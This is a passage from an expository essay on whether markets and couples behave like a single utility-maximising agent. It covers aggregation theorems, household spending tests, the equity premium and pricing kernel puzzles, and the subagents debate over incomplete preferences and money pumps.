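*Beyond the Mean* (2024) distinguishes a positive representative, who buys what the group buys, from a normative one, whose welfare also matches the group's. We can't tell from total purchases alone which we have. In an example from Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, a group always spends $1 on one good (say, bread) and $2 on another (say, wine). The price of bread rises from $1 to $32, and the price of wine falls from $64 to $32.

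If everyone has the same tastes and spends a third of their money on bread, the price change hurts the group as much as losing $1.50 at the old prices. But suppose the group is a bread lover with $1 and a wine lover with $2. The wine lover can now buy twice as much, which is worth an extra $2 at the old prices, while the bread lover loses the equivalent of 97 cents. By this measure, the group gains about $1.03. The group's total purchases are the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell even from a perfect record of them whether the price change did more good than harm.

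Kirman's remaining objection is that when a model with one representative consumer fails a test, the reason is unclear. The theory of how people behave may be wrong, or people may behave as the theory says but their combined behaviour may not match that of a single consumer. For example, total consumption in the United States responds less to changes in income than a standard theory of saving predicts for a single consumer. Some economists responded by giving that consumer more complicated expectations about the distant future. Richard Clarida instead produced a similarly weak response with a model of people who all follow the standard theory but are different ages.

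These are good reasons to be careful with representative agents, but they don't all count against the market's coherence. In Jerison's example, total demand does maximise a utility function, but that function is a bad guide to what the people want.

### Markets that act like one agent

Many markets do have a utility function if the distribution of wealth stays fixed. Edmund Eisenberg proved in 1961 that this is true whenever each person receives a fixed share of total income and, at given prices, divides it among goods in the same proportions whether rich or poor. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give a simple formula for the result. Let Eᵢ(p) be the cost to person i of one unit of utility at prices p, and let βᵢ be their share of income. The representative's cost E(p) satisfies

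ln E(p) = Σβᵢ ln Eᵢ(p).

Alice and Bob meet Eisenberg's conditions. If Alice always has 80 per cent of the income, the pair maximise 0.6 ln(peppers) + 0.4 ln(mushrooms). If she always has 20 per cent, the weights swap. With either share fixed, their combined purchases would pass GARP at any prices, so the purchases failed only because income moved between Alice and Bob.

The representative's tastes needn't resemble anyone's. If half of a group's income belongs to people who buy only peppers and the other half to people who buy only mushrooms, the group buys exactly what one person with the same total income would buy by spending half of it on each.

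George Constantinides showed in 1982 that complete markets also produce a representative, without Eisenberg's restrictions on tastes. Jamilov (2023), in *Heterogeneous Agents in Macroeconomics*, sets out the argument. In a complete market, competitive trading continues until nobody can gain without someone else losing. Under standard assumptions, including diminishing returns, there are then positive weights λᵢ for which the outcome maximises ΣλᵢUᵢ(xᵢ), the weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Now give an imaginary consumer the utility function

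U(z) = max ΣλᵢUᵢ(xᵢ), subject to Σxᵢ = z.

This is the highest weighted sum that people could reach by dividing the total goods z among themselves. If the imaginary consumer owned everything and faced the market's prices, its best choice would be to consume what the real people consume in total.

Equitable Growth's *A Non-Sokratic Dialogue on Social Welfare Functions* (2003) explains that a market weights people in inverse proportion to the value they get from a little extra wealth. That value falls as people get richer, so richer people get larger weights. For Alice and Bob, the weights are their shares of the wealth, and Constantinides's method gives the same utility functions as Eisenberg's.

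Redistribution therefore changes the representative agent, as Jamilov stresses. It leaves prices unchanged only under further conditions. Mark Rubinstein's 1974 results about investors, for example, require everyone's tolerance for risk to rise with consumption at the same rate. Jamilov also considers complete markets unrealistic, since people can't insure against every risk to their incomes.

A government could keep the weights fixed. Varian (1984), in *Social Indifference Curves and Aggregate Demand*, shows that if a government uses taxes and transfers to maximise a fixed measure of social welfare, total demand can look like one consumer's. A government that wanted to maximise the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities would keep them equally rich, so in a market with equal numbers of peppers and mushrooms, one pepper would always be worth one mushroom. But traders left to themselves have no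 reason to maintain that consistency.

Variety among people can also make a market more orderly. Kirman describes Jean-Michel Grandmont's result that if preferences are spread out enough, the market has a single, stable equilibrium. In the extreme case, the whole economy behaves like one consumer who always spends the same proportion of income on each good. People don't have to maximise anything for this to hold, as long as they stay within their budgets. So a market can look like a coherent agent for much the same reason that Becker's random shoppers produced sensible demand curves.

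### Bettors who learn together

In one special case the changing distribution of wealth makes the market wiser instead of incoherent. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, consider traders who all maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting. They trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. If trader i has a share wᵢ of the wealth and thinks the event has probability pᵢ, the price at which buyers and sellers balance is

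P = Σwᵢpᵢ.

So the price is an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ/P, and if it doesn't, by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − P).

Suppose Alice and Bob start out equally rich. Every day Alice thinks rain is 80 per cent likely and Bob thinks it is 20 per cent likely, so a rain ticket costs 50 cents. If it rains on the first day, Alice's wealth is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and Bob's by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Alice now has 80 per cent of the wealth, so the next ticket costs 68 cents (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

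A single person using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, could reach the same numbers. She would start by giving equal probability to two theories, that it rains on 80 per cent of days and that it rains on 20 per cent. After one wet day she would give the first theory a probability of 80 per cent and the chance of rain the next day would be 68 per cent. The traders' shares of wealth correspond to the probabilities she gives to her theories.

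This market fits the description of a coherent agent, because everyone in it wants only money and values it the same way. Its tastes stay fixed while its beliefs change with the evidence. So path-dependence alone doesn't show that a market is incoherent, since any agent that learns will answer the same question differently after different experiences.

The market also forecasts well. Beygelzimer and colleagues score a forecaster by adding up −ln(q) over all the rounds, where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A lower score is better. They prove that

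market's score ≤ trader i's score + ln(1/wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the trader's initial share of the wealth. With two equally rich traders the gap is at most ln 2, so the market gives the actual sequence of events at least half the probability that the better trader gave it. This holds for any sequence, even one that an enemy chose to embarrass the market.

They also simulated 100 traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs betting on an event that happened half the time. Over 150 rounds the price followed the observed frequency very closely, although no individual trader learned anything. But when the traders staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, as cautious gamblers often do, recent outcomes influenced the price too much and it stayed volatile.

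The same bets can produce the two distributions of wealth in the pepper market. The result looks stranger there because Alice and Bob differ in their tastes as well as their beliefs. If they agree on all their bets in advance, Constantinides's method still gives them a joint utility function, but it puts more weight on peppers if it rains and more on mushrooms if it stays dry. Neither of them cares more about peppers when it rains, so the weights change only because the weather determines who is rich.

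### Preferences over who gets what

Soares has a different reply to Wentworth. He says nobody claimed that a market must have preferences over its total goods. It might have preferences over who gets what, so that Alice gaining a pepper and Bob gaining one are different outcomes. The two versions of the pepper market would then start from different outcomes, so they could respond differently to the stranger without being inconsistent.

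This still excludes some behaviour, unlike letting an outcome be an entire history of the universe. If we assume that the market's utility rises when both traders are better off, the market can't accept a trade that both dislike. But this also makes the utility function much less useful. To work out what the market will do, we would need to know everyone's tastes and possessions, and we could then predict the traders' choices without a joint utility function. Economists wanted a representative agent so that they could avoid collecting all that information.

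The change also doesn't make the market's preferences complete. Any sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities with positive weights rises whenever they make a trade that benefits both, so many different functions fit the trades they accept. But these functions also rank gifts, and so predict transfers that never happen. With equal weights, for example, the sum would rise if Alice gave Bob some of her food when she had 80 per cent of the wealth, but she won't do it.

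Wentworth's side of the dialogue gives a related example with two offers. The first would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and the second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. Accepting both would have left Alice with two more peppers and Bob with no fewer mushrooms, so they pass up a sure gain, as John and David do with their pizza.

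Soares answers that capable traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off. He concedes that to have a utility function, a system must not only be unexploitable but also take sure gains like this one. He expects sufficiently capable traders to take such gains, but accepts that many existing systems don't. Wentworth has since come to think that contracts could give a market complete preferences, so the disagreement is now largely about which agreements traders can make and enforce.

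## Do market prices and household budgets look like the choices of one maximiser?

A couple is the smallest group that might act as one agent, and standard economic models treat a household as a single shopper. Browning and Chiappori (1998) tested this assumption in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, using Canadian household budget surveys. A single utility function fitted the spending of people who lived alone but not that of couples.

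### The symmetry test

Their test uses a surprising property of coherent shoppers. Suppose rents rise by a dollar per unit of space, and we give a shopper just enough extra money to keep her as well off as before. She rents a little less space and goes to the cinema, say, five more times a year. If cinema tickets rise by a dollar instead, and we compensate her in the same way, she must rent exactly five more units of space. Write xᵢ for how much she buys of good i, pⱼ for the price of good j and y for her income. Her compensated response is

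Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ·∂xᵢ/∂y

and if she is coherent, Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ for every pair of goods.

To see why, let E be the least she can spend at given prices and still reach a given level of utility. A small rise in the price of good i adds to E in proportion to the amount xᵢ she buys, so xᵢ = ∂E/∂pᵢ. Sᵢⱼ is therefore the second derivative of E with respect to the two prices, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

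For couples, Browning and Chiappori assume only that decisions are efficient, meaning that neither partner could do better without making the other worse off. The couple then acts as if it maximised U₁ + μU₂, where μ measures the second partner's bargaining power. If μ never changes, the couple is a coherent agent. But prices can affect μ. Suppose higher rents weaken the lower earner's bargaining position, because that partner would struggle to afford a place alone, and suppose the same partner is the one who likes films. A rent rise might then add three cinema trips to the couple's year instead of five. If ticket prices don't affect anyone's bargaining power, a rise in them still adds five units of space, so symmetry fails.

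The couple can't depart from symmetry in just any way, because prices affect bargaining only through the single number μ. The responses must have the form

Sᵢⱼ = Tᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is symmetric, bⱼ is the effect of the price of good j on bargaining power, and aᵢ is the effect of bargaining power on purchases of good i. One list of a's and one list of b's must account for every asymmetry, which is a real restriction once there are at least five goods. The couples' spending satisfied it.

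Chiappori and Ekeland (2011) report in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics* that several later tests had the same results. A family with three decision-makers would need a second pair of lists, so researchers have also used the test to estimate how many people make a family's decisions. But some couples who don't cooperate could pass too. Chiappori and Ekeland describe a model by Valérie Lechene and Ian Preston in which partners decide separately how much to contribute to things they share. If they share only one good, their spending has the same form.

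### Russian households

These tests also depend on a formula for how spending responds to prices, and the wrong formula could make a coherent couple fail. *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) avoided this by using GARP, which needs no such formula. It used eight rounds of data on spending on 21 types of goods and services by 108 single people and 148 couples in Russia, all employed and without children at home. All the single people passed, and 31 of the couples failed.

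With only eight rounds, passing is weak evidence that any one person is coherent. Couples who spent at random would have failed only about 13 per cent of the time. But if single people who spent at random failed equally often, the chance that all 108 would pass is less than one in a million, so the single people look coherent as a group. The couples failed 21 per cent of the time, more often than if they had spent at random.

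All 148 couples fitted the model of efficient bargaining, but this result means much less. Cherchye and colleagues could explain every couple's purchases by supposing that one partner controlled 60 per cent of the budget and the other 40 per cent, and that they sometimes swapped shares between rounds. Random spending would fail to fit this version of the model only about 2 per cent of the time, so almost any data would have fitted it.

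By contrast, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, found that households with more than one head were significantly more consistent in their grocery purchases than those with a single head. They studied two years of packaged food and drink purchases by 977 households in the Denver area. Larger households may buy food more regularly, which would avoid some of the small contradictions that come from stocking up. If so, we can learn little about bargaining from this result, but it still shows that the difference between singles and couples depends on the data.

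Economists often assume that people have the same tastes in a couple as they would alone, so that they can use single people's purchases to work out who gets what in a couple. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tested this by replacing each partner with a single person's revealed preferences and checking whether the couple's purchases could still come from efficient bargaining. If tastes are stable, there must be enough single people of each type to match the people in couples. Hubner rejects the assumption of stable tastes in Dutch, Russian and Spanish data. People who form couples may have different tastes to begin with, or their tastes may change afterwards. Browning and Chiappori's result holds in either case, because it requires only that people in couples are as coherent as single people, whatever their tastes.

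### National spending

National consumption data fit GARP surprisingly well. In 1982 Hal Varian tested American consumption in nine categories from 1947 to 1978 and found no violations. Taken at face value, this means that one shopper with fixed preferences could have made all these purchases.

The result is weak evidence because the country kept getting richer, and GARP can't detect incoherence when earlier budgets were too small to buy later baskets. Suppose spending rises from $100 to $105 and no price rises by more than 2 per cent. At the old prices, the new basket would have cost at least $105/1.02, or about $103, which is more than the old $100 budget, so any spending pattern would pass.

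Income growth can also hide a group's incoherence. In the pepper and mushroom example, Alice and Bob had $10 to spend each week, and their combined purchases failed GARP because each week's basket would have cost $9.80 at the other week's prices. If their total income had grown by 3 per cent between the two weeks, the second basket would have cost $10.09 at the first week's prices, more than the $10 they had then, and their purchases would have passed.

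Dean and Martin ran a harder test, treating the purchases of 30 different households as if one household had made them all. To remove the contradictions, they had to discard comparisons worth about 12 per cent of spending, compared with 8 per cent for 30 simulated households that spent at random. So the households didn't share one set of tastes. But in British data with broader categories of goods, Dean and Martin found no strong evidence that tastes differed.

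Economists can also model a country's employment and wages as the choices of a single household. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) built a model economy of many households that couldn't fully insure themselves or freely vary their working hours. They then looked for the preferences that would lead a single household to produce the same totals. Its utility function had to be unstable or lack diminishing returns, and economists often find the same when they fit a single household to American data.

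### The equity premium puzzle

*The Equity Premium* (Mehra and Prescott, 1985) is the most famous attempt to fit one maximiser to financial markets. Between 1889 and 1978, American shares returned about 7 per cent a year after inflation, and safe short-term lending returned about 0.8 per cent. The difference, about 6.2 percentage points, is the equity premium.

Mehra and Prescott imagined one household that consumes everything the economy produces. The household should want a higher return on shares because they do badly when consumption falls, which is when an extra dollar is most useful. But consumption growth didn't vary much. It averaged about 1.8 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 per cent.

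Suppose the household has the utility function c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and γ is its relative risk aversion. If shares are claims on total consumption, and the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve that is the same every year, then

ln(average return on shares) − ln(safe return) = γσ²

where each return is the amount that $1 becomes after a year and σ is the standard deviation of growth. The left side is about 0.06 and σ² is about 0.0013, so γ has to be about 47.

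A γ of 47 implies absurd caution. Someone with a γ of 2 would accept a certain $66,700 a year in place of an even chance of living on $50,000 or $100,000. With a γ of 47, she would accept $50,800, only $800 more than the worse outcome. Mehra and Prescott considered values up to 10, and the largest equity premium they could produce while keeping the safe interest rate below 4 per cent was about 0.35 percentage points.

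A high γ also makes the interest rate hard to explain. People with a high γ dislike any change in consumption, including growth, so if they expect to be richer later, they want to borrow now. With a γ of 10 and ordinary patience, the safe rate would have to be about 13 per cent to stop them. At 47, fear of bad years outweighs this and makes them want to save so much that the model matches the real interest rate only if they value next year's utility at about 55 per cent of this year's.

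Share returns vary so much that even 90 years of data give only a rough average. The standard error of the premium is nearly 2 percentage points, so the true premium could be under 3 points. But explaining even that premium would require a risk aversion (γ) of about 20, so sampling error can't be the whole explanation.

Mehra and Prescott concluded that the solution to the equity premium puzzle was probably a model that did not assume complete markets in which everyone trades freely. More than two decades later, they still described the premium as an order of magnitude too large for the standard theory. In a separate review, Mehra argued that all the proposed solutions failed in important ways.

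### What option prices reveal

The equity premium compares two average returns. Options allow a more detailed test, because their prices show how much investors will pay for a dollar that they receive only if the stock market ends at a given level.

Suppose an index can end the month only at whole-dollar values. A call option with a strike price of $100 pays the amount by which the index exceeds $100. An investor buys one call with a $99 strike, sells two with a $100 strike and buys one with a $101 strike. The package pays $1 if the index ends at exactly $100, and nothing otherwise. If the calls cost $5.54, $5.00 and $4.50 each, the package costs 5.54 − 10.00 + 4.50 = $0.04, which is the state price of that outcome.

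Dividing each state price by the probability of the outcome gives the pricing kernel:

K(s) = q(s)/π(s)

K is the price of a dollar paid in a given outcome, divided by the probability of that outcome. If the dollar costs 4 cents and the outcome has a 5 per cent chance, K is 0.8. For a single maximiser, K is proportional to the value of an extra dollar in that outcome. *Pricing Kernel Puzzles* (Härdle, 2025) explains that if this maximiser is risk-averse, K can't rise as the index rises, because an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person.

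Around 2000, Yacine Aït-Sahalia and Andrew Lo, Jens Jackwerth, and Joshua Rosenberg and Robert Engle separately estimated pricing kernels for the S&P 500 that rose over part of the range. Jackwerth found this pattern only in data from after the stock market crash of October 1987. *The Pricing Kernel Puzzle*, by Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth, documents it in several other markets.

If the estimates are right, anyone who just holds the index is wasting money. Suppose the index has a 10 per cent chance of ending at $100 and a 10 per cent chance of ending at $104. The right to receive a dollar costs 9 cents if it pays out in the first case and 10 cents if it pays out in the second. An investor could arrange to receive $104 when the index ends at $100, and $100 when it ends at $104. She would have the same chances of the same amounts, and save 4 cents. *The Pricing Kernel Puzzle in Forward Looking Data*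 (2017) credits Philip Dybvig and Brendan Beare with the general rule that, in a complete market, the index is the cheapest way to get its own distribution of payoffs only if the kernel never rises with the index. Brown and Jackwerth (2012) make a stronger claim in *The Pricing Kernel Puzzle*, that any risk-averse investor would gain by trading the options at these prices.

This isn't arbitrage, because the investor does worse if the index ends at $104, and she gains overall only if the two outcomes really are equally likely.

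### Is the rising kernel a measurement error?

Nobody can observe the probabilities, so researchers usually estimate them from past returns. Option prices reflect what traders know today, while a long history mixes calm and turbulent periods. That mismatch can produce a rising kernel where none exists. In this hypothetical calm month, traders know that a large move is unlikely, and the researcher doesn't:

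| Index | State price | True chance this month | Long-run chance | True kernel | Estimated kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 14 cents | 10% | 25% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Stays flat | 80 cents | 80% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Rises | 6 cents | 10% | 25% | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The true kernel falls steadily, as it should for a cautious maximiser, but the estimated one has a hump in the middle.

Rosenberg and Engle had already tried to address this with a model of changing volatility. In 2018 Matthew Linn, Sophie Shive and Tyler Shumway argued that the kernel falls as theory predicts when estimates make better use of current information, and Giovanni Barone-Adesi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020. *The Pricing Kernel Puzzle in Forward Looking Data* also avoids relying on past returns for the probabilities, but still finds a puzzle. Some recent estimates are U-shaped, with the kernel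 rising only where the index has gained a lot.

The original evidence is weaker than it looked in 2000, but the dispute is hard to settle because thirty years of monthly options give only 360 separate outcomes, and very few of those are large gains or losses. In slides from January 2025, Härdle still says that estimated kernels often do not fall steadily.

### Risk-lovers who look cautious

We couldn't infer much about individual investors even from a well-behaved pricing kernel. *Individual vs. Aggregate Preferences* shows that an economy can be risk-averse as a whole even if everyone in it likes risk.

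Here is one way this can happen. Suppose an economy has an 80 per cent chance of a boom, in which it produces $120 of goods, and a 20 per cent chance of a slump, in which it produces $90. Everyone's utility is the square of their consumption, so they all love gambling, but nobody can promise to pay more than they have. Each person therefore bets everything on one outcome.

If a dollar paid in a boom costs 67 cents and a dollar paid in a slump costs 33 cents, each dollar of wealth buys $1.50 in a boom or $3 in a slump. The expected utilities are 0.8 × 1.5² = 1.8 and 0.2 × 3² = 1.8, so people are willing to bet on either. The market clears if they spend $80 on the boom and $30 on the slump. The kernel, price divided by probability, is 0.83 in a boom and 1.67 in a slump, the pattern that ordinary caution would produce. A share in the whole economy costs $110 and pays $114 on average, a premium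 of 3.6 per cent over safe lending, even though nobody needs a reward for taking risks.

A bet on a slump is expensive here because slumps are unlikely and gamblers like long shots. If slumps were more common than booms, the same people would make the market look reckless. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences* warns that larger samples and replications can't detect such artefacts, because they are features of the group.

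### Which assumption is wrong?

Economists can start to explain the equity premium with risks that people can't trade. Suppose total consumption falls by 2 per cent in a recession. If everyone loses 2 per cent and γ is 3, the average value of an extra dollar rises by about 6 per cent. If instead one person in 25 loses half their consumption and nobody else loses anything, the average value rises by 28 per cent. An asset that does badly in recessions is then much less attractive than the fall in total consumption implies. This explanation fits Mehra and Prescott's own diagnosis, but it works less well for monthly options, since few people's jobs depend on whether the index ends the month slightly up or down.

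Investors may also have feared disasters that never came. With risk aversion (γ) of 4, a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing a third of all consumption would by itself justify an equity premium of about 2.5 percentage points. Beliefs are therefore a promising explanation, but a very flexible one. Given almost any utility function, we can find probabilities that explain any set of arbitrage-free state prices on a single date. So we can't test the claim that the market maximises something unless we also limit the beliefs we attribute to it.

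Another possibility is that economists have chosen the wrong utility function. Suppose people care only about consumption above the level they are used to. Someone who spends $50,000 a year and is used to $45,000 loses more than a third of what she cares about if her spending falls by $1,800. Her effective risk aversion is about ten times her γ, which explains much of the premium. Brown and Jackwerth similarly keep a single agent but let market volatility depend on a second variable. Their model can produce a rising kernel, though only with values rarely seen in real markets.

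If markets are complete and all traders are risk-averse and have correct beliefs, the kernel falls as total wealth rises, however much their tastes vary. But it can rise if traders disagree about the chances of each outcome. Suppose Ann thinks the chances that the market will fall, stay the same or rise are 50, 40 and 10 per cent, and Ben thinks they are 10, 40 and 50. If they are equally rich and both maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, prices reflect the average chances of 30, 40 and 30. If the true chances are 20, 60 and 20, the price of a dollar paid after a fall or a rise is 1.5 times the true chance of that outcome, and the price of a dollar paid after no change is 0.67 times the true chance, before any adjustment for changes in total wealth. Some recent estimates show this U shape, which disagreement can produce without risk-loving investors or a strange utility function.

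Disagreement seems the most natural explanation for a rising pricing kernel, since people do disagree about where share prices are going. Untradable risks and fear of disasters do more to explain the equity premium. An economist could still fit both the kernel and the premium with one agent by giving it unusual beliefs and habits. The Russian couples' choices are harder to explain this way, because GARP allows any stable tastes and makes no assumptions about beliefs.

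## Can side agreements turn a group of traders into a single agent?

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth proposed that a system that can't be exploited but has no utility function could be modelled as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any change, as Alice and Bob could in the pepper and mushroom market. He thought a person might work this way too, with competing wants in place of traders.

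Four years later he withdrew the claim that there was nothing wrong with such a system. Nate Soares had persuaded him that the members would do better by giving up some of their vetoes, and that the committee would then become a single agent.

### Many utility functions instead of one

Economists used several utility functions to describe incomplete preferences long before Wentworth did. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He showed that, under suitable conditions, some utility function still gives a higher expected value to whichever of two lotteries a person prefers. But this function also ranks pairs of lotteries that she can't compare, so we can't tell from it which pairs those are.

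In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a whole set of utility functions, U. For any two lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if EUᵤ(L) ≥ EUᵤ(M) for every u in U.

Suppose someone values an extra day off each month at between $100 and $300, and can't be more precise. We can describe her preferences with two functions, the first valuing the day at $100 and the second at $300. A job that offers one more day off and $200 less pay is $100 worse than her current job by the first function and $100 better by the second, so she can't rank the two. If the new job paid $50 more, it would still be $50 worse by the first function, so she still couldn't rank them. She has a preferential gap between the jobs. Raising the new job's pay by more than $100 would close the gap, because the new job would then be better by both functions.

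The members of a committee can also disagree about probabilities. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms for choices where the probabilities are not given. The resulting preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities that includes all the averages of its members. In some of these expected utilities, the value of a prize can depend on which state of the world occurs, but at least one combines probabilities with a utility function that gives each prize the same value in every state.

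None of these theorems implies that the committee members really exist, or determines what someone should do when her utility functions disagree. Wentworth adds a rule that the committee keeps what it has in such cases. This makes the committee unexploitable, but also makes it miss opportunities.

### Giving up a veto

Soares uses an extreme case to show how much traders can lose by vetoing offers. Alice and Bob can't trade with each other, and they know their market will soon receive one of two equally likely offers. One would give Alice $1 million and cost Bob $1, and the other would do the reverse. If they wait for the offer, whoever stands to lose the dollar will veto it. If they agree in advance to accept either one, each can expect to gain $499,999.50.

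Wentworth and David Lorell develop this idea in *Why Not Subagents?* with a longer version of their pizza example. As before, John's order is pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David's is anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. Both like cheese least and sausage most. They receive three offers, each to swap their current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new pizza.

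Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, which gives 125 equally likely sequences of offers. Without a contract, they end up with mushroom in 13 of these, because John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy and nobody offers them anything better.

John and David could agree that John will stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David will stop vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The table shows how many of the 125 sequences end with each topping.

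| Final topping | No contract | Both give up a veto | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Pepperoni | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Anchovy | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| Sausage | 61 | 61 | 61 |

If both give up a veto, they get less mushroom and more pepperoni, which they both like. But they also get slightly less anchovy, which is worse for David. He still gains overall if he values mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy at 1, 2 and 3, as Wentworth and Lorell assume, but he loses if he values anchovy at 10.

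Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise the contract. As soon as John and David sign it, they draw lots to decide who gives up a veto. Anchovy is the final topping in 28 of the 125 sequences if only John gives up his veto, and in 19 if both do. If John always gives up his and David gives up his with probability q, the average number of sequences ending in anchovy is 28 − 9q, which equals the original 21 when q is 7/9.

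The average amount of anchovy then stays the same, and six sequences in 125 move from mushroom to pepperoni. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain, no matter how much David likes anchovy.

This balancing doesn't always work. Suppose John and David started with mushroom and faced the same random offers. Without a contract, they would never end up with anchovy. Any concession from John would sometimes leave them with anchovy, whatever David did in return, so the only balanced contract would change nothing.

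### Strongly incomplete preferences

Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some three options A, B and C, it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy, so there is a preferential gap between mushroom and anchovy. No utility function fits these preferences, because anchovy would need the same number as both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni needs a higher number than mushroom.

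If there are finitely many options, no cycles and no such trio, a utility function exists. Having no preference then works like equality. If A is unranked against C, and C against B, then A and B must be unranked too, or the three would form such a trio. We can therefore sort the options into groups of equals and number the groups in order of preference.

So John and David don't have to rank every pair of toppings. If the lots require John to give up his veto and let David keep his, they still can't agree on whether to choose anchovy or pepperoni. But both toppings now rank above mushroom, so anchovy and pepperoni can share a number.

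Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. The members can gain from another contract as long as a forbidden trio remains, so they should keep signing contracts until the group has a utility function.

### What could stop them from signing?

The lots turn out badly for John two times in nine, when he gives up his veto and David keeps his. They then get anchovy in 28 of the 125 sequences instead of 21, mushroom less often, and pepperoni slightly less often. John would then want his veto back, so he and David need a way to enforce the contract.

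They also need similar beliefs about the offers. Suppose John thinks every topping is equally likely, while David thinks nobody will offer cheese and pepperoni is twice as likely as each of the others. David expects the randomised contract to reduce anchovy from 16 sequences in 125 to about 10, and if he values the toppings at 1, 2 and 3, he will refuse to sign. A contract in which he gives up his veto half the time would still suit them both, but if they disagreed more, there might be no contract that suits both. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people with different beliefs can also bet with each other, which might make a deal possible again.

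The example also treats foresight inconsistently, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. John and David think about future offers when they sign the contract, but then judge each swap as if it were the last. This combination could make sense if a designer or evolution set their preferences in advance. But if they think ahead while trading, they may want a mushroom pizza because a vegetarian might soon swap it for a sausage one, and they will want the mushroom pizza less as time runs out. Their contract would then have to be a plan for every situation instead of a ranking of toppings.

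Private information is a more serious obstacle for real groups. David may not know how much John dislikes anchovy, and John has a reason to exaggerate so that David will concede more. A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* cites Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem about a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to themselves. If either of them might value it more, no voluntary bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade whenever both could gain, unless an outsider subsidises them.

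For example, suppose the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best possible procedure produces a sale only if the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does, and it loses about 16 per cent of the potential gains. The theorem is about selling a single item, but people bargaining over vetoes have the same incentive to exaggerate. An outsider who knew both sides' true valuations would see them missing a gain, but they can't reliably secure it themselves, so it is hard to call their behaviour a dominated strategy.

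### Why aren't economists rich?

Wentworth and Lorell ask why economists who say that most real markets have no representative agent haven't become rich. If the economists are right, traders in those markets should be able to gain from further contracts, and anyone who arranged the contracts could charge for doing so.

Insurers, banks and exchanges earn money by arranging contracts between people who want different things. But some contracts that would be valuable are too costly to write or enforce. Few people would buy half of a stranger's future salary, because she could take the money and then work less. An economist can know that such a market is missing and still have no way to profit from it.

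The challenge also confuses two meanings of "representative agent". Once Alice and Bob have made every trade and bet they want in the pepper and mushroom market, a broker has nothing left to sell them, but the market still has no fixed utility function over its total goods. An economist can deny that markets have a representative agent in the sense of having such a function without believing that anyone is missing a profitable trade.

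Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies instead to preferences over who gets what. If a market lacks complete preferences of that kind, there may be unsigned contracts that would benefit everyone. The argument is useful for finding missing markets, but it gives economists little reason to think the whole market has a simple utility function.

### The money pump against incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has proposed using incomplete preferences in AI design, thinks the contract argument relies too much on the committee's rule of keeping what it has. A single agent with the same preferences could follow a better rule.

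*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a simple money pump for someone with incomplete preferences. Suppose she has an apple and can't rank it against an orange, even if one of them comes with a penny. A trader offers her an orange for the apple, then offers to give back the apple for the orange and a penny. Neither trade goes against her preferences, so she may accept both and end up a penny poorer. But she may also refuse the second trade, which would leave the trader with her apple instead of his orange.

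Wentworth's committee avoids this pump by refusing to give up the apple. But if the trader's second offer were instead the apple and a penny in return for the orange, the committee would still refuse the first trade and miss a free penny. John and David make the same mistake when they refuse to accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni.

Thornley's policy is never to choose something worse than an option already declined. If she swaps her apple for the orange, she won't later accept an apple minus a penny. He adds a second rule, which is never to settle for something worse than what she could still get. So when she knows she will be offered the apple and a penny, she swaps her apple for the orange. She can then keep the orange or take the apple and the penny, but she won't end up with only the apple.

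The policy never makes her act against her preferences. Suppose she declined A and must now choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy excludes it, so she must choose C. That would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both B and C would be worse than A, and she would have had no reason to decline A.

### A pump that forces her to pay

Johan Gustafsson's book also contains a stronger pump. The woman with the apple knows that she will receive four offers, and that the offers stop as soon as she accepts one:

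- pay 1 cent and keep the apple;
- pay 2 cents and keep the apple;
- swap the apple for an orange;
- swap the apple for an orange and pay 1 cent.

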